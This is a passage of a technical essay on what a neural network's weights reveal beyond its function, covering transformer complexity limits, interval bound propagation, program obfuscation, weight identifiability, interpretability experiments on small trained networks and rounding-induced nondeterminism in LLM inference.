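(0 and not 1) or (not 0 and 1)

Transformers of this kind can check whether the brackets in such a formula match. But evaluating formulas of any length is among the hardest problems in a class called NC1, whose circuits may have more layers for longer inputs. If one of these transformers could evaluate them in one pass, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Most experts believe they are different, though nobody has proved it.

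If they are right, we know without running any of them that every transformer that meets Chiang's conditions gets some formula wrong, whatever its weights. We do not know how long the formula has to be, and it may be far too long for any real context window. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their results hold only for long enough inputs, and that a transformer may easily solve the same problems on short ones.

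The limit is also only an upper bound, so transformers may be unable to solve some problems in TC0. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) reports a conjecture that such problems exist. Even if weights that solve a problem exist, training might not find them.

A chatbot, however, runs its network again for each new token and takes in what it has already written, which Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem does not allow for. A model could evaluate the formula above by writing out simpler versions of it:

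1. (0 and 0) or (1 and 1)
2. 0 or 1
3. 1

Researchers call such intermediate text a chain of thought. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey the results in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* and conclude that transformers that write a chain of thought are strictly more powerful than those that do not. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine by generating t tokens. If the number of tokens can grow polynomially with the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the yes-or-no problems that are solvable in polynomial time, including evaluating formulas.

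*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives an example of such a text, in which each token records one step of the machine: the state it enters, the symbols it writes and how it moves along its tapes. The forward pass then only has to compute the next step from this record. So to conclude that a chatbot can't solve a problem, we need to know how many tokens it may write as well as its architecture.

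### Carrying an interval through a network

We cannot distinguish a good model from a bad one using facts that hold for almost all weights. We need the particular weights, and the simplest way to use them to draw a conclusion about many inputs at once is to run the network on intervals instead of single numbers.

The network from Bollig that returns the larger of two numbers computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, we can work out the smallest and largest value each step could give.

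| Step | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ | −1 | 1 |
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 0 | 1 |
| ReLU(x₂) | 0 | 1 |
| ReLU(−x₂) | 0 | 0 |
| Output | 0 | 2 |

This proves that the output lies between 0 and 2 for all infinitely many inputs in the square. Each step is safe because, if the numbers going in lie within their intervals, the number coming out lies within the new one. Adding two numbers adds the ends of their intervals, multiplying by a negative weight swaps the ends, and ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers. This method, called interval bound propagation, takes about as much computation as four forward passes, according to *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022).

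The true largest output is 1. The method gives 2 because it combines ReLU(x₁ − x₂) = 1 with ReLU(x₂) = 1, although no single input can produce both, since the first requires x₂ = 0 and the second x₂ = 1.

Depth makes this worse. If the two-neuron function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) is applied repeatedly, starting with x between 0 and 1, the true output stays between 0 and 1, but the width of the interval roughly doubles with each application.

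| Number of copies | Interval the method gives | True range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | −6 to 4 | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | −14 to 8 | 0 to 1 |
| 20 | −2,097,150 to 1,048,576 | 0 to 1 |

Every interval in the table is correct, but the last one is too wide to be useful. Each copy adds new slack because the method treats its two neurons as if they had separate inputs, and the next copy multiplies the slack it receives.

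*Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) proves that the same thing happens with rotations, which do not change size. If we turn a square by 45 degrees, an upright box that contains it must be about 1.4 times as wide. If we then turn that box by 45 degrees, the upright box that contains it must be twice as wide as the original square, although the square itself is upright again and would fit in a box of its own size. After ten turns, the box is 32 times as wide as it needs to be.

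Better methods track how the network's intermediate values depend on the inputs. In Bollig's network, x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and over that range ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. The other two terms add up to x₂, as we saw earlier, so the output is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + x₂ = (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which is never more than 1.5. Splitting the problem into the cases x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ < x₂ gives the exact bound of 1, because the output is x₁ in the first case and x₂ in the second.

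This extra accuracy takes more computation. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes interval propagation as the fastest and loosest of the main methods. It says the slower α-CROWN gives the tightest bounds among methods that do not always reach an answer. α-CROWN adjusts the slopes of such straight lines until the bound is as tight as possible. According to *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023), computing the exact interval is intractable for ReLU networks, as we would expect from the NP-completeness results.

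A loose bound can still settle a question. The bound of 2 is enough to show that the output of Bollig's network never exceeds 5, but not enough to show that it never exceeds 1.8, which is also true.

### What code gives that queries do not

People who can only send inputs to a network and see its outputs cannot calculate such bounds, because they do not have the weights. They can still ask about any single input, so it might seem that with enough cleverness they could learn everything about the function that someone with the weights can.

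Cryptographers studied what a program's code reveals beyond its outputs because they hoped to build an obfuscator, a tool that rewrites a program so that it computes the same function but its code is of no use to a reader. Ideally, a person could efficiently work out from the rewritten code only what they could also work out by running the program on inputs of their choice. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010, first published in 2001) that no obfuscator can achieve this for all programs.

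Their proof begins with two programs. Choose two random strings of 128 bits, a and b, and keep them secret.

- Program S returns b if its input is a, and 128 zeros for any other input.
- Program T takes the code of another program as its input. It runs that program on a and returns 1 if the result is b, and 0 otherwise.

Someone who can run both programs but cannot see their code gets only zeros from S unless they guess a, and each guess has a chance of about 1 in 3 × 10^38 of being right. T returns 1 only if they submit a program that returns b when given a, which is just as unlikely. They therefore cannot tell S from a program that always returns zeros.

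Someone who has the code of both programs can run T once on the code of S. If T returns 1, they know that S returns something other than zeros for some input.

Scrambling the code does not change this, because a scrambled version of S still returns b when given a, so T still returns 1. The person with the code needs only a program that computes the function, and does not have to read or understand it.

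Barak and colleagues then combine the two programs into one, with an extra input that selects which to run. For programs with inputs of a fixed size, the scrambled code of S might be too long for T to take as input. They solve this with cryptographic functions whose outputs look random, assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. They also construct programs whose original code anyone can recover in full from any program that computes the same function, though someone who can only run them cannot feasibly learn even one particular bit of that code.

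The result also covers threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers, on the widely held assumption that factoring large numbers is hard. These circuits are easy to turn into ReLU networks, because if s is the number of true inputs to a gate, then ReLU(s − k + 1) − ReLU(s − k) is 1 when s is at least k, and 0 otherwise. Some ReLU networks therefore have weights that reveal facts no feasible number of queries would reveal.

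These are still facts about the function, since the complete table of S's inputs and outputs would have b in the row for a. But that table has 2^128 rows and, like GPT-2's, is too long for anyone to write out.

Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived", and it does not show that every network's weights reveal as much. At the other extreme, suppose we know that a network computes a linear function of two inputs. If its outputs at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 1, 4 and −1, the function must be 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1, and the weights can add nothing to what we know about it. The theorem rules out a method that hides everything in every program, but some things in some programs can stay hidden. It is therefore consistent with the result that people can plant behaviour in a network that its weights do not reveal.

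### From the function back to the weights

For some networks, the complete function determines the weights, apart from changes that affect no output. Two such changes, which we made to network A earlier, are always possible in a ReLU network. We can swap two neurons in the same layer, or rescale a neuron by multiplying its incoming weights and dividing its outgoing weights by the same positive number. Rescaling leaves the output unchanged because, for example, ReLU(10z) = 10·ReLU(z). Here are both changes applied to a network with two neurons.

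| Change | Network | Output at (3, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) + 5·ReLU(x₂ − 4) | 3·2 + 5·1 = 11 |
| Swap the neurons | 5·ReLU(x₂ − 4) + 3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) | 5·1 + 3·2 = 11 |
| Multiply the first neuron's inputs by 10 | 0.3·ReLU(20x₁ − 10x₂ + 10) + 5·ReLU(x₂ − 4) | 0.3·20 + 5·1 = 11 |

The table shows only one input, but the three networks agree on every input. A layer of 100 neurons can be ordered in about 9 × 10^157 ways, and each neuron can also be scaled in infinitely many ways.

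The graph of a single neuron shows how a function can reveal weights. The function 3·ReLU(2x − 8) is 0 up to x = 4 and then rises with a slope of 6. The graph shows the position of the bend and the slope, but not whether the formula is 3·ReLU(2x − 8) or 6·ReLU(x − 4). These two formulas differ only by rescaling.

*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) traces such results back to Héctor Sussmann and Charles Fefferman. In 1992 Sussmann studied networks with one hidden layer and the activation function tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. He showed that if such a network has no superfluous neurons, its function fixes the weights up to swapping neurons and reversing signs. Signs can be reversed because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so 2·tanh(3x + 1) equals −2·tanh(−3x − 1). Rescaling is not possible with tanh, since tanh(2) is about 0.96 and 2·tanh(1) is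 about 1.52. In 1994 Fefferman gave conditions under which the function of a tanh network with more layers fixes the architecture as well as the weights.

For ReLU networks, Grillo and Montúfar prove that if the input and every hidden layer have at least two units, there is a region of weight settings, with positive volume, in which the function determines the weights up to swapping and rescaling units. The shape of the function's bends gives part of the evidence about the weights. The boundary where a later neuron switches on or off bends where it crosses an earlier neuron's boundary, so we can tell from the function which of the two comes first.

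They also prove that other weight settings lack this property, even when nobody could remove a neuron without changing the function. Bollig's network for the larger of two numbers is a simple example. It needs all three of its neurons, but for any number c the following network, which has the same architecture, computes the same function:

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − c) − ReLU(c − x₂) + c

The last three terms always add up to x₂. The second and third neurons both bend at x₂ = c, but their bends cancel, so the function does not depend on c. With c = 7 and inputs (3, 2), the network computes 1 + 0 − 5 + 7 = 3, the correct output. Networks with different values of c cannot be turned into one another by swapping or rescaling neurons.

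To recover a ReLU network's weights from its function, we also have to know its architecture. Suppose a network with one input and a single hidden layer of two ReLU neurons computes |x|. The graph has one bend, at 0, and a nonzero slope on each side, so both neurons must switch at 0, in opposite directions. The network must therefore be network A, up to swapping and rescaling the neurons. But if a third neuron is allowed, ⅓·ReLU(x) + ⅔·ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) also computes |x|, as does every other way of splitting the first neuron. If the architecture may include the bare x, network B computes |x| too.

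The theorems also assume that we know the function on a continuum of inputs, such as all numbers in some range. No finite list of inputs chosen in advance is enough, even for a single neuron ReLU(x − t), because the neuron returns 0 for all of them if t is large enough. The extra neuron in network C did this in the tests up to 1000. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) therefore studies separately when finitely many samples are enough to recover the weights.

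These theorems assume a continuum of inputs, but GPT-2 accepts only sequences of tokens. They therefore do not show that its weights could be recovered, even from the complete table of its inputs and outputs, which has 10^4814 rows. People who compare trained networks have only a tiny part of such a table, and two networks that agree on every tested input may have learned different procedures.

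## Experiments on small trained networks

Some trained networks accept so few inputs that a computer can run the network on every one. Listing the outputs gives us the whole function, and we also have the weights. Researchers have trained such networks to find out whether the function determines which procedure a network has learned, and whether studying the weights can replace running every input.

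### Adding numbers on a clock face

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add two whole numbers from 0 to 58 modulo 59, which means subtracting 59 if the sum is 59 or more. There are 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible pairs. The researchers trained each network on 80 per cent of them and kept only the networks that got all the others right.

A network turns each input number into a list of numbers, its embedding. In the networks Zhong and colleagues studied most closely, the embeddings place the 59 numbers around circles, like hours on a clock face. There are at least two ways to add with such a circle. On an ordinary clock, where each hour takes up 30 degrees, they work like this for 10 + 3:

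- The Clock procedure adds the angles. The 10 is at 300 degrees and the 3 at 90, which makes 390, or 30 degrees after a full turn. That is the position of 1.
- The Pizza procedure finds the point halfway between the 10 and the 3. It lies in the direction of 15 degrees, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim. Doubling 15 gives 30 degrees, the position of 1.

The pairs 0 and 1, 11 and 2, and 6 and 7 also add up to 1, and their midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint, as if the clock face were cut into pizza slices. The Pizza procedure needs only absolute values, which two ReLU neurons can compute, as they do in network A, whereas the Clock procedure has to multiply numbers that depend on the two inputs.

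The Pizza procedure fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, like 10 and 4 on a clock, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. No two of 59 evenly spaced numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. The trained networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from one such network, it answered only 32.8 per cent of the pairs correctly.

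The network gives each of the 59 possible answers a score and chooses the answer with the highest one. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the Clock procedure gives answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). The Pizza procedure multiplies this by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so its scores also depend on how far apart a and b are. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the procedures apart. They compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention always gives both positions the same weight.

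| Measurement | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity: how similarly the scores respond to a small change in either number's embedding | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance: 0 if a − b alone determines the correct answer's score, higher if it matters less | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The first network fits the Pizza procedure, which first adds the two embeddings and so treats them alike. The second fits the Clock procedure. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between the two extremes, the trained networks switched fairly sharply from one type to the other. Many networks used neither procedure. Only about 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had circular embeddings, and Zhong and colleagues left the others for future study.

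Both networks in the table answer all 3,481 pairs correctly, so they are functionally equivalent if we count only the answers as output. They are not equivalent if we count the 59 scores, because they differ in distance irrelevance, which is calculated from the scores. The experiment therefore shows that networks with the same perfect answers can use different procedures, but it does not show this for networks with exactly the same scores.

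### A dispute between people who have all the weights

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, downloaded these same two networks and concluded that both use the same procedure. For neurons that belong to the same circle, the sums that enter the first layer of ReLU neurons form a cloud of points, one for each input pair. The Clock procedure should give a ring, since it places every result on the rim, while the Pizza procedure should give a filled disc. They found a disc in both networks, and two directions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation.

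They also proved a theorem about neurons whose input is the sum of a wave that depends on a and a wave that depends on b, as is approximately the case for these first-layer neurons. Under some further assumptions about how training sets the starting points of the waves, the cloud must be a disc or a torus (the surface of a doughnut), not a ring. They found the torus in networks that place the two embeddings side by side instead of adding them. They conclude that the Clock procedure is possible but does not arise naturally.

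*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the common procedure more abstractly, as an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Under this theorem, the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 identify any number from 0 to 14. Similarly, each group of neurons in the Pizza network responds to numbers at roughly regular intervals, such as every fourth number, and several groups together identify the answer. The paper still acknowledges low-level differences between the two networks.

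Both sides can be right about what they measured, because the disc concerns the sums that enter the first layer and distance irrelevance concerns the final scores. They disagree about which differences are enough to make two procedures different. As in Church's point about functions in intension, the answer depends on how strict a standard we choose. Both teams had every weight and could run every input, so the disagreement did not come from missing information about the operations or the function.

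### How many explanations fit one network

A network can also fit several descriptions at once. Take XOR, the earlier task of telling whether one of two inputs, a and b, is 1 and the other 0. We can check that a or b is 1 but not both, or we can check for a without b and for b without a. The following network does both and adds the results:

½·ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a + b − 1) + ½·ReLU(a − b) + ½·ReLU(b − a)

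The network returns 1 for yes and 0 for no. If we count any output above ¼ as a yes, the first two neurons alone give the right answer for all four inputs, and so do the last two. Each pair matches a different description of the task.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used two methods common in mechanistic interpretability to count the explanations that fit a network trained on XOR, with two hidden layers of three neurons.

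In the first, they deleted parts of the network and looked for circuits, meaning subnetworks that still gave the right answers. They found 85. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", so that the gates agreed with the neurons' values. They found an average of 535.8 ways per circuit, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

In the second, they started from a procedure and looked for neurons that could be carrying out its steps. To test each match, they replaced the values of these neurons with values from a run on another input and checked that the output changed as it would if those neurons were carrying out the procedure's steps. They tried only two procedures, and both passed perfectly, at a total of 159 combinations of procedure and place in the network.

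When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. The median fell when they trained one network on up to four tasks at once. Each count is for a network with fixed weights, so the freedom to swap or rescale neurons does not account for the number of explanations.

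In these experiments, preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that we always need a single explanation. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

Part of the excess surely comes from the task, because XOR has only four inputs on which to test a description. Méloux and colleagues also tried a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers but could not search the rest, so they do not know whether the whole network has that many. It is still unknown whether the problem is as severe in language models.

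### Comparing procedures without stating them

It may be possible to tell whether two networks work alike even if nobody can settle on one description of a network. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a test that does not require stating the procedure. They make modified copies of one network by changing parts that do not affect how it does the task, then compare the original's intermediate values with those of a modified copy and those of the second network. If the two networks share a procedure, the second network's values should be closer than the copy's about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If the copy's values are always closer, the score is 0.

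To check the test on networks whose procedures they already knew, the researchers wrote six procedures by hand and translated them into transformers. Each procedure decides whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and compare it with 1 to 10, and two look for duplicates by counting. The researchers then generated 100 networks for each procedure, with different weights and architectures. Pairs of networks with the same procedure scored high. Pairs with different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting procedure averaged 0.01.

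So the test can give a graded answer, which suits the dispute about the Clock and the Pizza better than a yes or no. But making the modified copies requires already knowing which parts of a network matter for the task, and this is uncertain because Méloux and colleagues found many valid circuits. The 600 networks were also all at least 96 per cent accurate, but not all 100 per cent, so some of the differences between them may be differences in the function they compute.

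### What a limited number of experiments can establish

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, built two systems that behave identically in a stricter sense than the two adding networks. Each has a few units that switch on and off partly at random. The units influence each other in loops in one system and form a chain in the other. After a set delay, both have exactly the same output probabilities for every input. Nobody who only sets the input and reads the output at that delay can tell them apart, however many trials they run. With a recording of one internal unit as well, an observer needs only about 17 trials to reach odds of 20 to 1 on which system it is.

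He and colleagues also trained 30 networks to read a string of six binary digits and report, after each digit, whether the number of 1s so far was odd. There are only 64 such strings, and all 30 networks reached 100 per cent accuracy. Each network had six hidden units, which store information as it reads the string. They investigated how many of these units carry the odd-or-even information.

Suppose a network has read 101, which has an even number of 1s, and in a separate run has read 100, which has an odd number. He and colleagues copied the values of a few hidden units from the second run into the first and let the network continue with three more digits. If these units carry the information about whether the number of 1s is odd or even, the network should now answer as if it had read 100. They tried this with all 512 combinations of beginnings and endings, so they knew the exact success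 rate for every set of units. The smallest set that worked more than 90 per cent of the time had two units in ten of the networks, three units in nineteen and four units in one.

These counts depend on the 90 per cent threshold. If the best pair of units has a success rate just below 90 per cent, a little more training can raise it past the threshold and change the count from three to two, although the accuracy stays the same. He and colleagues proved that the number of experiments needed to confirm such a claim grows with the inverse square of the distance from the threshold, so halving the distance requires about four times as many experiments.

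They then turned to language models, which have far too many inputs to list. In one test the model had to finish sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". At the 90 per cent threshold, the smallest GPT-2 needed three of its 144 attention heads to carry the answer. Five models with the same architecture, trained from different random starting weights, each needed only two. Researchers often estimate such success rates on a batch of prompts and treat the estimate as exact. When a claim was wrong by half a percentage point, this method accepted it 38 per cent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 per cent of the time with 2,000.

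For seven further models with up to 7.6 billion weights, He and colleagues wrote down 223 claims of the form "at most k heads are enough" and predicted how many experiments each would take. They confirmed 220 of the claims, each with at most a 5 per cent risk of accepting a false claim, and 89 per cent of the experiment counts fell within the predicted range. Finding one suitable set of heads establishes such a claim, but showing that no smaller set is enough requires ruling out every smaller set. For pairs of heads, this took 100,000 to 300,000 experiments per model.

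The experiment shows that certain heads carry the answer for most prompts of a stated kind, but not what those heads calculate or what happens with other kinds of prompt. He and colleagues point out that even people who have the weights need such experiments.

### Proving how often a network is right

The other group of experiments tests whether knowing a network's weights makes it possible to answer questions about its function with less computation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough to run them all, and the networks were right on an average of 99.92 per cent of them.

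Gross and colleagues worked out how the networks, which have one layer with a single attention head, find the largest number in the input. The head gives each position a weight that is multiplied by about 3.4 for each increase of one in the number there. For the input 12, 40, 7, 25, the position with 40 gets about 100 million times as much weight as the position with 25. The head then copies the number it attends to, so the output is 40.

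They used this knowledge to prove that a network is right on at least a given percentage of inputs. Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a program, given the weights of any network with this architecture, never returns a number above the network's true accuracy. The second is the trace of the program's run on one network. The trace makes up nearly all of the proof, so they measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

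They wrote 102 such programs and ran them on all 151 networks. The table gives rounded numbers of operations for four of them.

| Method | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Check combinations of two numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging trick described below | 2 million | 34.9% |

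The second method relies on how attention mixes information. For the input 12, 40, 7, 25, it checks simpler inputs with the same largest number, the same last number and only one other number, such as 12, 40, 12, 25 and 7, 40, 7, 25. Gross and colleagues proved that if the network gets all these simpler inputs right, it must also get the original right, because a mixture of 12 and 7 cannot cause a larger error than the worse of the two alone. The method also saves work by reusing intermediate results.

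The shorter methods never handle three numbers together. They use the worst case for whatever they leave out, which loosens the bound, as carrying intervals through a network does. The averaging trick reduces this looseness. Suppose we want the smallest value of y + (z − y), where y is between 0 and 10 and z is between −0.1 and 0.1. The true answer is −0.1. Minimising the two parts separately gives 0 and −10.1, so the bound is −10.1. But if we first move the average of the second part over z, which is −y, into the first part, the y terms cancel and only z remains, which gives the exact answer.

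The slack can also build up from step to step, and Gross and colleagues found that it did so even in this one-layer network. The attention scores come from multiplying several weight matrices. Replacing each matrix with a simple approximation causes only a small error in the scores, but the bound on that error was orders of magnitude larger, which made the resulting guarantee useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that small irregularities in trained weights often have no short explanation that would let a proof ignore them.

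Accuracy is an average, so we could also estimate it from about 18,500 random inputs, as in the example of GPT-2 and commas. The estimate would very probably be closer to the truth than the guarantee of 95.31 per cent, but it would not be certain, as the proof is. Running every input gives the exact accuracy with certainty, but it soon becomes impossible as the lists get longer. For lists of ten numbers instead of four, there are about 10^18 inputs. By the formulas that Gross and colleagues give, running them all takes about 170 billion times as much work as before, while the second method takes only about six times as much.

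A proof of this kind also tests an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends turning an explanation into a bound and judging it by how tight the bound is and how little computation it takes. A mistaken explanation will give a poor bound, because the proof must assume the worst about everything the explanation gets wrong. This test could help to choose among the many explanations that fit a network, but more than one of them may do well.

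Gross and colleagues list several limits of their work. The networks have no layers of ReLU neurons, the task is artificial, and the proofs gave no new insight into how the networks work. They could not find a way to prove with little computation that the head copies numbers correctly, although they understood in general that it does.

### Estimating an average from the weights

If we accept estimates that are not certain, we can directly compare using a network's weights with sampling its outputs. The Alignment Research Center, which also funded the work by Gross and colleagues, studies methods that estimate a network's average output without running it on any input. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) tested such a method on networks with random weights. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a network in which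 every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer, and its width is the number of neurons in a layer. Each input number is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

For a single hidden layer, the calculation is easy to do by hand. Consider this network:

2·ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂) − ReLU(x₁)

The sum 3x₁ + 4x₂ also follows a bell curve with mean 0, and its standard deviation is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The average of ReLU(z) over such a curve is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, times the standard deviation. The average output is therefore 2 · 0.399 · 5 − 0.399, or about 3.59. An estimate from 1,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.18.

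With more layers, the sums that enter the later neurons no longer follow exact bell curves, because they add up outputs of ReLUs. Wu and colleagues describe the distributions with numbers called cumulants. The cumulants of order one are the averages, and those of order two say how much the values vary and how they vary together. Higher orders describe how a distribution departs from a bell curve, for which they are all zero. The method, cumulant propagation, works as follows:

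1. Choose the highest order to keep track of, K.
2. Write down the cumulants of the input. The averages are 0, each number has variance 1, and all the others are 0.
3. At each multiplication by weights, calculate the new cumulants from the old ones. This step is exact if the old ones are.
4. At each activation function, estimate the new cumulants with a series that the method cuts off after a certain number of terms. This is where errors arise.
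5. At the output, return the cumulants of order one, which are the estimated averages.

Keeping more orders makes the estimate more accurate but requires much more arithmetic. In networks with four hidden layers, the mean squared error fell roughly in proportion to 1/n^K, where n is the width. So with K = 3, doubling the width made the error about eight times smaller.

Sampling takes more arithmetic per run in wider networks but does not get more accurate. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers, their best method needs about n times less arithmetic than sampling to reach the same error, if the network is wide enough and the target error is small enough. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU, which is not a polynomial.

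The team compared the methods on networks of width 256, using about 17 billion random inputs per network to find the true averages. For the same amount of arithmetic, their best versions had a mean squared error around 1,000 times smaller than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. The comparison counts arithmetic operations, not time, and the current program spends most of its time on steps that add little to this count. The team expects to be able to improve this.

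The advantage was greater for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last layer so that each output was 1 if a certain value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, which made the average output a probability. A sample of 5,695 random inputs usually contains no example of an event that happens once in 570,000 runs. With a similar amount of arithmetic, the new method estimated such probabilities with a typical error of less than 30 per cent. A method like this might reveal rare faults such as network C's.

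But these networks are untrained. The theorems give the average error over random choices of the weights, so they do not guarantee an accurate estimate for any one network, and training makes weights far from random. Wu and colleagues say that their method would not work well for the whole of training. When they used it to train a small network to copy a random one, it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest treating trained weights as a mixture of randomness and structure learned in training, but leave this for later work.

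They conjecture that for any way of estimating an average, including sampling, there is a method that works from the network's mechanism and does at least as well. If this is true, we could estimate how often one chess network would beat another without having them play a game, an implication they call bold. The conjecture assumes that we also know how training arrived at the weights. They expect that methods for trained networks will need this history, which a file of weights does not contain.

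The method also needs a formula for the distribution of the inputs. Formulas exist for bell curves and for the possible positions in some games, but for ordinary text people have only examples. Wu and colleagues also list this as an open problem, so people still use sampling for questions such as how well GPT-2 predicts Wikipedia articles.

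## Measurements of the same model run on real hardware

Chips round their numbers, and the rounded result depends on details that the weights do not fix. So far we have ignored this and treated the forward pass as the same arithmetic on any chip or on paper.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of leading digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, illustrates this with a format that keeps three decimal digits. The exact sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, but the format stores it as 1250. Real formats work in binary and keep more digits. For example, float32 keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits.

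Because of this rounding, the order of addition can change the total. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, because 0.1 is too small to change 10^20, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab also added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all within 10^−16 of the correct one.

A neuron in the largest GPT-2 adds up as many as 1,600 products, and the weights do not specify the order of addition. The weights therefore determine one function over the real numbers, but not which rounded version of it a machine computes.

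Rounding can make networks that compute the same function in exact arithmetic give different outputs. Bollig's network for the larger of two numbers computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂). For the inputs 0.1 and −10^20, it calculates 10^20 + 0 − 10^20 and returns 0. The network x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which is equivalent in exact arithmetic, correctly returns 0.1. Networks A and B still agree after rounding, because doubling a binary number changes only its exponent.

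The theorems about transformers with a fixed number of bits also depend on the order of evaluation. Bergsträßer and colleagues say that their results hold for a fixed order, and that anyone who assumes a different one has to recheck the steps that rearrange sums.

### Eighty answers to one question

A chatbot usually gives different answers when asked the same question twice. This alone does not show that the function has changed, because a program normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities from the forward pass. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature zero the program always takes the most probable token. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices, makes those choices repeatable but does not remove numerical differences in the forward pass.

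Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, an open-weight language model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace, and eight with "New York City".

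A language model's forward pass normally contains no operation whose result depends on which of a graphics chip's (GPU's) many cores finishes first. When the company repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was the same to the last bit. This is evidence against the common explanation that the GPU adds the cores' results in whatever order they finish.

The cause was the batch size, the number of requests the server processed together. With a large batch, each core can compute whole sums, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the program may split a single sum among several of them. Splitting a sum can change its result, for example when adding 0.1, 10^20, −10^20 and 0.1.

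| Method | Total |
|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | 0.2 |
| One core adds from left to right | 0.1 |
| Two cores add two numbers each, then combine their results | 0 |

Each rounded method gives the same total every time, but the method can change with the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server. A user who repeats a prompt may therefore get a different answer.

The differences in the probabilities are usually tiny, and at temperature zero they change the text only when the two most probable tokens are almost equally probable. But the chosen token becomes part of the next input, so one change can affect everything after it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then repeated them in batches of varying size. The two outputs for a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before they first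 differed, and most had almost no run of matching tokens after that.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the GPUs can also change a model's answers. The effect is strongest in models that write long chains of thought, where an early rounding difference can lead to different reasoning and affect accuracy.

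### Making the answers repeatable

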